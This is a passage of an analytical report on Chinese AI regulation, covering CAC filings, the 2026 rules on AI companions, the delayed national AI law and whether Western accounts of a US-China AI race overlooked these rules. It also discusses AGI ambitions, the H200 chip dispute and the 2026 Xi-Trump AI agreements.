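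A reader's view of how the CAC behaves can also change whether development first or control first looks more likely. If the agency would have demanded a filing almost whatever the leadership wanted, the filing is weaker evidence of the leadership's priorities. Raising the filing's probability under development first from 0.30 to 0.60 makes that hypothesis more likely than control first, by 34 per cent to 23.

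The multiplication also treats the facts as independent evidence, which they aren't quite, because the research exemption was part of the softened July text. Counting the exemption separately barely changes the result, but counting five concessions from the same text as five independent facts would greatly exaggerate the case for development.

Officials relaxed the duties on accuracy but kept an outright ban on prohibited political content. This fits poorly with the view that development simply comes first, and with the idea that every priority shifts with the economy. It fits better with a mixed answer, in which control over political content stays the top priority while the importance of growth relative to other aims rises and falls.

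### AI companions: softer for companies, stricter for children

Rules on AI companions are a test of how much the state cares about harm to ordinary people, a part of the ranking that the calculation leaves out. Many users form emotional attachments to chatbots that play a friend, relative or lover. A user can become dependent on such a chatbot even if it never produces banned political content.

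The CAC published a draft in December 2025. It covered services for the public in mainland China and left out companies' internal tools and products for users overseas, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, warned that it could bring significant new compliance burdens. The CAC and four other agencies issued the final measures on 10 April 2026. AI Safety in China compared the two texts:

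| Subject | December draft | April final | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services covered | All human-like AI | Services with continuous emotional interaction; tutoring and productivity tools exempt | Softer |
| Users at risk, for example of suicide | A person must take over the conversation | The provider must take "necessary intervention measures" and contact a guardian or emergency contact | Softer |
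| Encouraged uses | Included cultural transmission and elderly care | Also childcare and support for special groups | Softer |
| Protected mode for minors | One mode | Several modes for different ages; parental consent specifically required under 14 | Stricter |
| Virtual partners and relatives for minors | No complete ban | Complete ban | Stricter |
| Content for minors | No specific clause on these harms | Ban on content that may encourage unsafe behaviour, extreme emotions or bad habits | Stricter |

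The concessions resemble those of 2023. A company with millions of users would have struggled to have a person take over every dangerous conversation, and officials replaced that duty with one companies could meet. They also exempted educational and office tools, including some of the uses of AI that matter most to the economy.

Adults kept some protection. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) describes mandatory reminders after two hours of continuous use, pop-up warnings when a user shows signs of dependency, and a right for users to control their data. These rules restored some of the protection adults had lost in 2023, when officials decided that the duty to prevent overreliance on chatbots would cover only minors. The cycle theory could explain this change, since Chinese leaders were more confident in 2026. It could also simply be that AI companions had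 become popular and people had begun to worry about them.

Some evidence supported the worry about children. Xinhua cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors by the China Youth and Children Research Center. Over 60 per cent had used AI, and more than 20 per cent said they wanted to chat only with AI, not with real people. The ban on virtual partners and relatives, reported in Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026), addresses this concern directly.

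Companies seem to have taken the measures seriously. On 7 July, eight days before the measures took effect, the Russian newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported that the largest Chinese developers had begun switching off their AI characters. Xinhua names Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao among the services that suspended what it calls "AI agent features". It doesn't give their reasons, but the new rules are the obvious explanation given the timing. If so, the state accepted a commercial cost to limit emotional dependence.

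This is stronger evidence for Sheehan's second goal than anything in the 2023 measures, and it is a reason not to extend Zhang's claim about weak protection to the later rules. But Zhang did expect the government to act decisively once an AI risk became "clear and present", and dependence among children is a fairly visible risk. The changes between the draft and final versions suggest that officials put protecting children ahead of companies' convenience but are more willing to compromise on protecting adults.

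The companion rules also complicate the bureaucratic reading. The CAC again took the lead, but this time it regulated how long people talk to a machine and how attached they become to it, which goes well beyond checking content. Either the agency's interests are broader than censorship or it is extending its jurisdiction, and both may be true.

### The AI law that keeps being postponed

A national AI law could decide which agency leads and give the main duties a stronger legal basis than departmental rules provide. When the State Council announced in June 2023 that it would prepare a draft, Sheehan thought one might appear later that year or in 2024. The State Council repeated the promise in its 2024 plan, but no draft followed.

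By May 2025 the wording had become vaguer. The State Council's annual plan referred only to advancing legislative work for AI's "healthy development", which AI Safety in China describes as an apparent step back. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan, who had led one group's unofficial draft of an AI law, argued that the approach was evolving and had not stalled. In Zhang's account, legislators would add AI provisions to other laws when those laws were revised, agencies would issue "small, fast, and targeted" rules, and a comprehensive law would come eventually.

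Zhang Linghan had given the Road Traffic Safety Law as an example, and later events confirmed it. On 25 August 2026 the justice minister, He Rong, presented a revision of the law to the legislature's standing committee, and the *People's Daily* opened its report with the provisions on self-driving cars. The newspaper listed ten bills for that session, and none was an AI law.

Legal scholars kept writing their own drafts. In April 2026 a group at Nanjing University proposed a 13-page "basic law", less than half the length of two earlier proposals from other institutions. AI Safety in China reports that two articles in state media that month argued against a unified law, partly on the grounds that it would be too rigid for such a fast-changing technology. In July, China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) carried the views of two legal scholars who wanted rules for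 particular sectors first. They thought legislators should focus for now on removing barriers to AI development, though they also wanted to move algorithm registration and security assessments into higher-ranking law when the time was right.

The official tone then changed, starting with a press conference on 31 July. An NDRC spokesman promised to speed up the AI law and said that humans must direct AI's development, according to Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*. On 3 November, another NDRC official, Wang Ruomeng, promised faster work on "basic" and comprehensive AI legislation. Caixin reported the remarks the next day and noted that China still had no dedicated national AI law.

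The delay does little to show which reading is right. A government that put control first could do without the law because the CAC already had its filing system, while one that put development first might have feared that a law would burden companies. The cycle theory explains the loss of urgency after ChatGPT and the renewed promises of 2026, but it doesn't easily explain why the plan was still vague in May 2025, months after DeepSeek had restored official confidence. The weak economy might be the reason.

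The NDRC, which is responsible for economic planning, made the latest promises. At the July press conference, its spokesman spoke of a "dynamic balance" between development and security, the news site TMTPost reported. If the NDRC has a large part in the drafting, the law may be friendlier to industry than the CAC's first drafts have been, but that is a guess until officials publish a text.

The Nanjing proposal suggests what to look for in one. It would prohibit large-scale unlawful surveillance and limit the state's own use of AI, which the three founding sets of rules barely address. It also lists a capacity for "social mobilisation" among the features that can make an AI system high-risk, in much the same words the CAC has used since 2018.

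## Did Western accounts of an AI race overlook these rules?

Many American officials and executives argue that the United States and China are racing towards decisive AI capability, and that policy should help America get there first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's version of this view, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI.

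Critics accuse these people of assuming that nothing holds Chinese developers back. That accusation could refer to any of four claims:

- China does not regulate AI.
- China has rules, but they do not bind anyone.
- The rules bind what AI says to the public but leave developers free to make it more capable.
- The rules bind for now, but the state can lift them whenever it likes.

A writer can also leave Chinese rules out altogether, as everyone had to before the first draft of August 2021.

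### Before there were rules to miss

Critics often cite Mark Zuckerberg's testimony to the US Senate in April 2018 as an early example of a technology company using China to head off regulation, and Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* presents it as one of the first. Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had come to answer for Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained data on some 87 million users.

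Zuckerberg's original remark was milder. In CNN's transcript, *Facebook CEO Mark Zuckerberg Testifies Before Congress* (2018), Senator Orrin Hatch asks which new laws would help, and Zuckerberg suggests three kinds. The last would require special consent for sensitive features such as face recognition but leave American companies room to innovate. Without that room, he says, they will fall behind Chinese competitors and others "who have different regimes". He evidently thought China's rules were looser, but he did not say it had none. Four years later, the deep synthesis provisions required Chinese face-editing apps to prompt users to get separate consent from the person whose face they alter.

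Others made a stronger claim about data. *AI is an Ideology, Not a Technology*, a 2020 essay in WIRED, summarises what it calls the usual narrative, in which China will overtake the West because it lacks the limits that liberal democracies place on data collection. That narrative became much harder to defend in November 2021, when China's personal information law took effect.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up under the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, issued its final report in March 2021, five months before the CAC's first draft. The commission's *Chair and Vice Chair Letter* called China an AI peer in many areas and described the country's domestic use of AI as a "chilling precedent". This concern was about how the Chinese state uses AI rather than how it treats AI companies. According to Transformer, the commission recommended a fivefold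 rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. Neither proposal depends on Chinese companies being unregulated.

The best-known formal model of an AI race is older still. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman imagined several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and one leads by 0.2. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The leader then sets its safety level at only 0.2, because the other team could overtake a more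 cautious leader by taking no precautions. The risk of disaster is therefore 80 per cent. If e is 0.5, the other team has less reason to gamble, so the leader can raise its safety level to 0.4 and the risk falls to 60 per cent. The model has no term for a regulator, so only a team's own fear of disaster restrains it.

In the model, if a law forced the trailing team to keep its safety level at 0.3 or higher, the leader could raise its own to 0.5 even with full enmity, and the risk would fall from 80 to 50 per cent. Only rules that prevent disasters would count as safety here. A rule about how a chatbot discusses Chinese history would slow the trailing team somewhat without making its AI less dangerous, so it would count in the model as lower capability. That would still widen the gap and let the leader be more cautious, provided the leader knew about the rule. If American developers are the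 leaders, overlooking Chinese regulation could make them less careful than their lead allows.

### What race writers said once the rules existed

In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay against AI safety regulation. By then, two of China's three sets of rules were in force and the third had been published in draft. Andreessen called a Chinese victory the greatest single risk of AI, and described Chinese consumer apps such as TikTok as front ends to a "centralized command and control AI". Guzman (2023) reports that the essay's discussion of the contest with China ends with the words "We win, they lose." Wladawsky-Berger (2023) summarises the essay's view of China's aim as "authoritarian population control".

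Andreessen complained that the Chinese state controls AI too much, which is almost the opposite of what critics say people who write about an AI race believe. Yet he also wanted American companies to build AI as fast and aggressively as they could, so that China would not win. A state that insists on controlling everything its AI does should find it harder to move fast. His two positions are consistent only if that control hinders Chinese developers little, and in the same month Helen Toner and two co-authors argued in Foreign Affairs that it hindered them considerably.

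Leopold Aschenbrenner came closest to discussing Chinese regulation directly. He published his essay series "Situational Awareness" in June 2024, shortly after OpenAI fired him. In the chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that a lead of only months might be enough. He thinks China could compete by building power plants faster than America and stealing the key algorithms from American laboratories. He allows that China might be held back if its leaders decide that AI threatens the Party and "impose stifling regulation," but he "wouldn't count on it."

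The Interim Measures had been in force for ten months when Aschenbrenner wrote this. Some companies had already waited months for the CAC to accept a filing, and others had given up on generative AI. He treated regulation as something Beijing might try one day. He knew about Chinese censorship, since he lists the screening of text messages among the Party's abuses, but his passage on regulation does not mention what the censors already required of chatbots.

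The mistake weakens his main argument only a little. He expects the danger to begin "if and when" the Party decides that AGI matters and mobilises for it, and a government that did so could easily relax rules made for chatbots. Even the rules in force in 2024 did not apply to unreleased models, where he expects the decisive progress to happen. He also argues that the United States should keep a large lead to allow more time for safety work, and this does not depend on China being unregulated. The Chinese rules matter mainly for judging how close the race was in 2024, and he might have thought it less close if he had considered them.

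Later that summer, China came up in the debate over SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required developers to test their most powerful models for catastrophic risks before release. Transformer reports that Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, paid for a website that warned Californians the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The slogan doesn't refer to Chinese rules, but it is persuasive only to someone who believes that Chinese developers face no similar burden. Their burden was heavier in that they had to satisfy officials before launching a public chatbot, but lighter in that the Chinese tests did not measure the dangers the Californian bill was about.

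David Sacks, Trump's first White House adviser on AI, made the same assumption more openly in January 2025. Trump had just revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, which had imposed basic safety reporting requirements on AI companies, according to *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026). DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day. Sacks said the model's success proved Trump right, because the Biden order had hamstrung American companies "without asking whether China would do the same". But DeepSeek had been on the CAC's algorithm register since June 2024, and China already required chatbots to undergo a security assessment before launch. Sacks would have been right to make the narrower point that the Biden order covered powerful models during training and China's rules did not.

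OpenAI's submission to the White House in March 2025 mentions China more than thirty times, according to Transformer's count, and brings it into every policy proposal. In its most specific claim about Chinese restraint, OpenAI warned that the race would in effect be over if Chinese developers had unfettered access to data while American ones could not rely on fair use, the copyright doctrine that allows some copying without permission. The Interim Measures restrict that access on paper by requiring Chinese developers to respect intellectual property. But the requirement is vague, so OpenAI may have been roughly right about practice, though it did not make this stronger argument.

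The most categorical claim comes from the historian Niall Ferguson, who described two AI races in June 2026, one between companies and one between superpowers. Ferguson (2026) writes that neither is "in any meaningful sense regulated" and that only money and physical limits hold them back. By then the CAC had accepted filings for more than 700 generative AI services, and its labelling rules were in force. The phrase "in any meaningful sense" could exclude censorship rules, on the view that they do not regulate the race itself, but read plainly, the sentence is wrong about Chinese companies.

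### Which claims have an author?

The table sets each statement against the rules that existed when its author made it.

| Who | When | China's three founding sets of rules | Position on Chinese regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zuckerberg | April 2018 | Not yet drafted | China has a different regime, apparently a looser one |
| National Security Commission on AI | March 2021 | Not yet drafted | None in its leaders' letter |
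| Andreessen | June 2023 | Two in force, one in draft | The Party uses AI to control people |
| Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | All in force | China might regulate one day, but probably won't |
| Campaign against SB 1047 | Summer 2024 | All in force | None in its slogan |
| David Sacks | January 2025 | All in force | Implies that China would not restrain its companies |
| OpenAI | March 2025 | All in force | Implies that Chinese developers may use any data they like |
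| Ferguson | June 2026 | All in force | Neither side is meaningfully regulated |

Only Ferguson says outright that China does not regulate AI, although Aschenbrenner and Sacks rely on a similar claim. None of these writers clearly argues that the rules exist but do not bind. Sheehan attributes that view to foreign commentators in general, and OpenAI's remark about data could be a narrow version of it.

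Members of Congress came closest to saying that the rules restrict speech rather than capability. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, quotes a complaint that China insists its AI "reinforce the core values of the Chinese Communist Party". Another speaker warned against adopting China's regulations. The speakers knew about the rules and broadly understood their purpose, but they cited them as an example of what America should avoid and did not ask whether they slowed Chinese developers.

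Aschenbrenner also comes close to claiming that the state can lift its rules at will. He writes that if China stole an advanced American model, it could outrun the United States by being less cautious, including through less "unreasonable regulation and delay". He is describing what a determined government could do, and there is some evidence for it, since Chinese officials took only three months in 2023 to soften draft rules that developers disliked.

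Writers who described an AI race hardly used the two most defensible arguments that Chinese rules did not matter to it. Someone making that case in 2024 could have cited the exemption for unreleased models and the concessions of July 2023. Either would have been a stronger argument than implying that the rules did not exist.

The omission matters most in arguments against American regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the idea behind them, that a state should cut or postpone any rule that slows its own developers, win the race, and deal with the risks afterwards. Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws made this argument in 2025, warning that America would otherwise lose to China, but Congress rejected the ban. That September, Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) reported that Senator Ted Cruz put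 beating China ahead of regulating AI.

The argument that regulation would set American companies back against Chinese ones depends on how much regulation slows each, but its supporters usually offered an estimate only for the American companies. Abiri makes a different objection, that a lead is not worth much because rivals catch up so fast. The performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months.

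Calls for export controls or military spending do not depend on the comparison in the same way. Someone can believe that China regulates its chatbots strictly and still want to keep advanced chips from its army. Anthropic, which favours strict export controls, warned in its paper *2028* (May 2026) that authoritarian governments could soon use AI to repress people on an unprecedented scale. China's strict control over what chatbots say hardly weakens that warning and, if anything, supports it, because it shows the government using AI rules to limit what its citizens can read.

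### Who read the rules, and when

Many people outside China took the rules seriously, and much of their work was free to read in English. Toner and two other scholars translated the recommendation rules in January 2022. Sheehan and Du went through the algorithm registry's user manual that December. DigiChina held its forum on the draft generative AI rules in the spring of 2023, while the public could still comment. By the time Andreessen published his essay, English-language readers could quickly have learned what China required of news feeds, face-swapping apps and chatbots.

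Further accounts followed, including Sheehan's paper on how the rules get made, which the Carnegie Endowment published in July 2023. Concordia AI, in Beijing, published a long report on AI safety in China in October 2023 and has covered the subject in its newsletter. In 2024 ChinaTalk published Bit Wise's account of the filing procedure under the title *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a direct reply to those who said that safety testing would let China win the race.

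BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, made Sheehan's 2023 paper a core reading. Its staff say they cover Chinese policy in a more structured way than other governments' policies because they expect students to know less about how China makes policy. That decision is sensible, and it is also a sign of how unfamiliar the subject was to people who worked on AI risk.

Some Western writers complained about this kind of oversight. *AI Safety Needs To Get Serious About Chinese Political Culture*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, raises the concern that Aschenbrenner's picture of China came from a crude analogy with the Soviet Union and lacked even a superficially informed analysis of what China thinks about AI. Its author admits to being no more of an expert.

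China specialists knew the rules well, and people in Congress knew them in outline. The rules made much less impression on the investors, executives and former AI lab researchers who wrote the most widely read accounts of the race.

### The charge that the race is a fiction

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, made the fullest case that the race story is wrong about China in his June 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. In a passage from the paper that appears in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he argues that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, but that the stronger versions of the race story come almost entirely from the West. He says the real race to AGI is between companies mostly headquartered in the United States.

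He and the researcher Kristy Loke address regulation in an article for The Wire China, *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*. They write that policymakers are told there is "little intention to regulate and little discussion of risk in China", and that companies use this claim to lobby against oversight at home. They counter that the State Council had been working on an AI law since mid-2023 and that a 2024 Party resolution proposed an oversight system for AI security. They also note that Chinese experts launched a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes in February 2025, and that Premier Li Qiang announced an action plan on global AI governance that summer.

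This selection is strange because Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke name none of the three sets of binding rules that had been in force for about two years or more, one of which officials were using to delay chatbots. They only briefly mention regulation that binds companies, when they refer to censorship and to the "regulatory red lines" that lead to self-censorship in Chinese models. The AI law they cite first still has no published draft. Their conclusion that China intends to regulate is right, but they support it mostly with plans and institutions, which are weaker evidence than the rules.

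They also don't say who tells policymakers that China has little intention to regulate. Sacks's remark fits the description well, and Ferguson later wrote something similar. Most of the others in the table didn't address the subject or said something vaguer.

In April 2026 Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, including the editor of Transformer, finished a longer paper, *When the Chips Are Down*, which traces how technology companies used the race to promote their own policies. The Transformer article, by one of the co-authors, draws on this paper. It presents evidence about Chinese strategy, in particular how little AGI features in China's main plans, and about what American companies gained from the story of a race.

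In 2017, according to a New Yorker report that the article cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI would need billions of dollars in public money to match it. One official later concluded that the warning was a sales pitch. Scale AI, whose chief executive warned Congress that China was outspending America on military AI, won a $249 million defence contract in 2022. In 2025 a Meta-funded lobby group ran advertisements about the race, and its head said that a patchwork of state laws would let China "surge ahead".

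Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, interviewed for the article, was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. A Chinese participant said that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one person's remark, but it suggests that falsely portraying China as unrestrained could help make it so.

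Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy), funded two of the think tanks that the article credits with shaping Biden's China policy. This funding is no reason to doubt the documents.

Many of the people who accused race writers of misunderstanding China overlooked the rules too. The Transformer article omits them, as the earlier one did. It describes China's plans for spreading AI through the economy but never mentions the algorithm registry, the Interim Measures or the filing procedure. He and Heeks, in *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, reviewed 62 academic publications and sorted the criticism into three kinds: that the story exaggerates China's capabilities, that it serves technology firms and defence contractors, and that it has harmful consequences such as militarisation. Ignorance of Chinese regulation is not one of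 the three.

### Ignorance, interest or judgement?

Lack of expertise is the kindest explanation, and it suits Aschenbrenner best. He had no obvious reason to hide the rules. He could easily have acknowledged them and made the same argument, and a writer who knew about the Interim Measures would hardly have speculated about whether Beijing might regulate AI some day. He also had money at stake, but later and in a different way. The hedge fund he started after the essay bet on chips, energy and data centres, and a race with China was good for such investments whether or not the CAC tested chatbots. The fund was worth 45 billion dollars before what Jacobin's *The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites’ Impunity* (2026) calls its "spectacular implosion" in July 2026.

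People in government are less likely to have been unaware of the rules. Transformer, citing WIRED, traces the export controls of October 2022 to a few officials who had overlapped at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, among other places. Toner worked at the same centre and had helped to translate China's recommendation rules nine months before the controls. It is hard to believe nobody in this circle knew that China regulated algorithms. They more likely thought the rules were irrelevant to whether China should have advanced chips, and on that particular question their view was reasonable.

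This is the best example of a considered judgement, but it is inferred from where people worked. Nobody in the table said they had weighed the Chinese rules and found them unimportant. People who had done so would normally say it, if only to answer an obvious objection that had been in print since the Foreign Affairs article of June 2023.

Commercial interest explains the lobbying better. A company that opposes safety testing benefits if lawmakers think China has none, when in fact Chinese developers have to pass tests before launch. The company does not need to lie, because a slogan about China taking the lead creates that impression. Andreessen was frank about how well the subject worked, saying that his conversations about AI policy in Washington "go very differently" once China comes up, according to Mollman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. ‘go very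 differently’*.

The explanation has limits. Some of the critics He and Heeks reviewed think that people who talk of an AI cold war partly believe in it, and a sincere believer with a financial interest may never notice which facts he leaves out. People with an interest in deregulation also don't always ignore China's rules. At the Senate hearings, speakers used the rules as a warning, on the theory that regulation is what authoritarian states do. Companies with different interests also draw opposite conclusions from the race. Nvidia says America wins by selling its chips to the world, while Anthropic favors keeping them from China.

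Another possibility is that many Americans think of China as a single hostile actor, and so do not expect a regulator in Beijing to restrain a company in Hangzhou. McInerney's *Yellow Techno-Peril* (2024) connects the rhetoric of an AI arms race with anti-Chinese racial stereotypes and the idea of a clash of civilisations. This might explain why so few people noticed the omission, but it is hard to test against any particular text.

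Commercial interest most likely explains the omissions in the campaign against SB 1047 and in OpenAI's submission, since both left out facts that would have weakened their case and both came from organisations that had the resources to find them. Sacks's remark could be a lobbyist's habit or a simple mistake, and Aschenbrenner's was probably a mistake. There is almost no sign that these writers had considered the Chinese rules and judged that they do not restrain the race, though that position would have been easier to defend than anything they published.

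## Do the rules show that China is not racing?

The fact that China regulates AI does little to establish that it is not racing to build AGI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, writing in The Wire China in 2025, concluded that China "is not presently racing towards AGI", based partly on evidence of the country's plans to govern AI. The binding rules might seem to support this further, since a government in a hurry seems unlikely to make chatbots wait for permission. But a country can regulate AI and still race to build AGI.

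### From regulating to holding back

At least four other things would have to be true before the rules could show that China is not racing:

| What would have to be true | What is known |
|---|---|
| The rules cover the work that could lead to AGI | Mostly false, since the Interim Measures exempt models the public cannot use |
| The rules slow that work | They have delayed launches, but nobody has measured an effect on training |
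| Officials accept slower progress for the sake of safety | They have accepted delays mainly to control what chatbots say |
| The state is not speeding up the same work in other ways | The rules cannot show this |

Strict rules may even have prepared the way for a push to use AI. In a conversation ChinaTalk published in May 2026, Matt Sheehan described the Party's usual approach to a new technology as "control, harness, govern". With the internet, officials cracked down on popular bloggers in 2013 and soon afterwards launched the Internet Plus campaign to spread online services through the economy. Laws on personal data and action against monopolies came later. With AI, the control phase ran from 2021 to 2023, and the government is now harnessing the technology through the AI Plus initiative. Sheehan thinks the April 2026 rules on AI companions mark the start of the "govern" phase.

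The pattern has only one clear precedent, and spreading AI through the economy is different from building the most capable system. Still, if Sheehan is right, officials wanted to feel in control before AI spread further, so the trouble companies had with the censors in 2023 doesn't show that the state wanted less AI.

A country can also regulate AI heavily while taking weak precautions against the dangers people associate with AGI. Sheehan says that Chinese laboratories' testing for such dangers is "nowhere near the level" of American laboratories' testing, partly because Chinese companies already must meet so many official requirements that they do not add voluntary tests. A September 2026 column in Jewish World Review cites Concordia AI's finding that only five of China's ten leading developers had reported safety test results with any release over the past year.

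### What the state's plans say about AGI

Better evidence comes from the government's economic plans. Transformer calls AI Plus the most comprehensive blueprint for China's AI strategy and notes that it doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The plan's main purpose is to get industries to use AI, and its most urgent aims are to strengthen the economy and cope with demographic problems. The NDRC, the state's economic planner, has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. People who think of AI this way expect it to be enormously important, but they don't expect one country to win everything by reaching some threshold first.

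The omission of AGI is some evidence of the state's priorities, though a plan for putting AI into factories and hospitals is not the obvious place to announce a bid for AGI. In the much broader 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, the government does promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer reads this cautious wording as a sign that the state has not committed to any particular approach.

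Translation adds to the uncertainty. The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, more literally means "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so the planners may have meant a system with many uses rather than one that matches people at most cognitive tasks. Leaders who were sure that AGI would decide their contest with America would probably have written something firmer, at least if they were willing to say so publicly.

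Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke add that in 2025 most of China's influential policy advisers did not think AGI was imminent and saw existing methods as promising but probably insufficient. The AI advances of 2026 may have changed some minds. Official language about danger did change. In July Xi warned about loss of control, and in November the Party journal *Qiushi* published an article on an "intelligence explosion". Anyone who takes an intelligence explosion seriously no longer sees AI as a technology like electricity, but might conclude either that China should slow down or that it should hurry.

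Transformer also reports that the Chinese government has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which Transformer considers necessary for any serious large-scale, state-led attempt at AGI. This is good evidence against a Chinese Manhattan Project but weaker evidence that China is not racing, because the American government has not centralised computing power either. Private companies lead the American effort, and Chinese companies could lead China's with official help. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found that the Chinese government was already working to increase the supply of computing power and data for large and small firms.

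### What the laboratories want

The heads of several Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, have said they want to build AGI. Officials have accepted filings from such companies, so they evidently do not treat that ambition as a reason to keep a chatbot off the market.

China's AI companies have much less money than their American rivals. Zhipu raised about 2 billion dollars in total from its funding rounds and stock market listing, while Microsoft alone put 13 billion into OpenAI. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) cites an estimate that private investment in AI is about 23 times as high in the United States as in China. That estimate leaves out state money, which matters more in China.

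However, spending is a poor guide to how close the contest is. The Fudan article also reports that in March 2026 the best American model was only 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one on Arena, a benchmark. If companies that are supposedly not racing can stay within months of the leaders, their smaller budgets will do little to reassure a government worried about Chinese AGI.

Some Chinese scientists doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who heads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, argue that true AGI must be able to interact with the physical world. This view would give Chinese researchers a reason not to copy the American approach even if they had all the chips they wanted. Researchers who hold it can still pursue AGI, as Zhu's institute does.

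For most companies, money and chips probably matter more than theory. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI told Transformer that betting everything on computing power would make little sense for laboratories with fewer advanced chips and less capital. Kyle Chan thinks the companies are racing in other ways, such as making models cheaper and putting AI into machines, and attributes this partly to industry constraints and partly to government policy. Both explanations suggest that some of the apparent restraint would disappear if chips became plentiful.

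### The chips Beijing did not want

The most revealing episode concerns the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip that the United States now lets some Chinese companies buy. According to the Fudan article, the US Department of Commerce had approved about ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, by the time of the May 2026 summit. Each could buy up to 75,000 chips, for a total of roughly 750,000. When the article came out on 25 May, Nvidia had not delivered any.

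Trump said China had not approved the purchases because it wanted to develop its own chips. Julian Gewirtz, a former senior China official on the US National Security Council, similarly said in the ChinaTalk conversation that Chinese laboratories wanted to buy Nvidia chips but regulators forbade it. The Fudan article puts more of the blame on Washington. The American government wanted a share of the revenue and required the chips to pass through the United States for testing, which increased Chinese fears of tampering. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said there were still few orders six months later, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

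If China's leaders expected AGI within two or three years and believed that the first country to build it would dominate the rest, they would surely have accepted a fee and an inspection. Their reluctance to do so is fairly strong evidence that they are not sprinting to AGI.

Refusing the chips is much weaker evidence of restraint, because a government preparing for a long contest might do the same to build up its own suppliers. Domestic chips already made up more than 41 per cent of AI accelerator shipments in China in 2025. The refusal may also have reduced Chinese companies' access to computing power less than it seems. According to Chinese press reports, large companies were buying better, restricted Nvidia chips, and Chinese companies could also rent computing power in data centres abroad.

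China's planners blocked Meta's $2 billion bid for Manus, a Singapore-based maker of AI agents with Chinese founders, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*. That decision fits the idea of a long contest too, since a state indifferent to AI capability would have had less reason to stop the sale.

### What China and the United States agreed in 2026

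Before 2026 the US and Chinese governments had held one official dialogue on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a mismatch between the delegations, with technical experts on the American side and political and foreign policy officials on the Chinese side. That November, Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The second round of the dialogue never took place.

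Xi and Trump revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026, and met again in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Their governments described the results somewhat differently:

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Talks on "guardrails", and a protocol to keep powerful models from "non-state actors" | A government-to-government dialogue on AI |
| Washington, September | A dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents | The same |
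| Shenzhen, November | Agreement that humans should take part in any major military action involving AI | A call by Xi for coordination on security risks and for AI that stays under human control |

The September commitments are the firmest because both sides published them in nearly the same words. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two versions side by side. The White House calls the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI, so the name does not mean that Beijing agreed to negotiate about superintelligence.

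The November commitment is harder to verify. Bessent announced it on American television after returning from Shenzhen. The official Chinese account in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) includes Xi's remark about human control but no agreement on military AI, and it doesn't mention the round of dialogue that the two sides had promised for that month. Xi may well have agreed in private, and the promise would fit China's earlier position on nuclear weapons. But it is difficult to hold China to a commitment that only the United States has announced.

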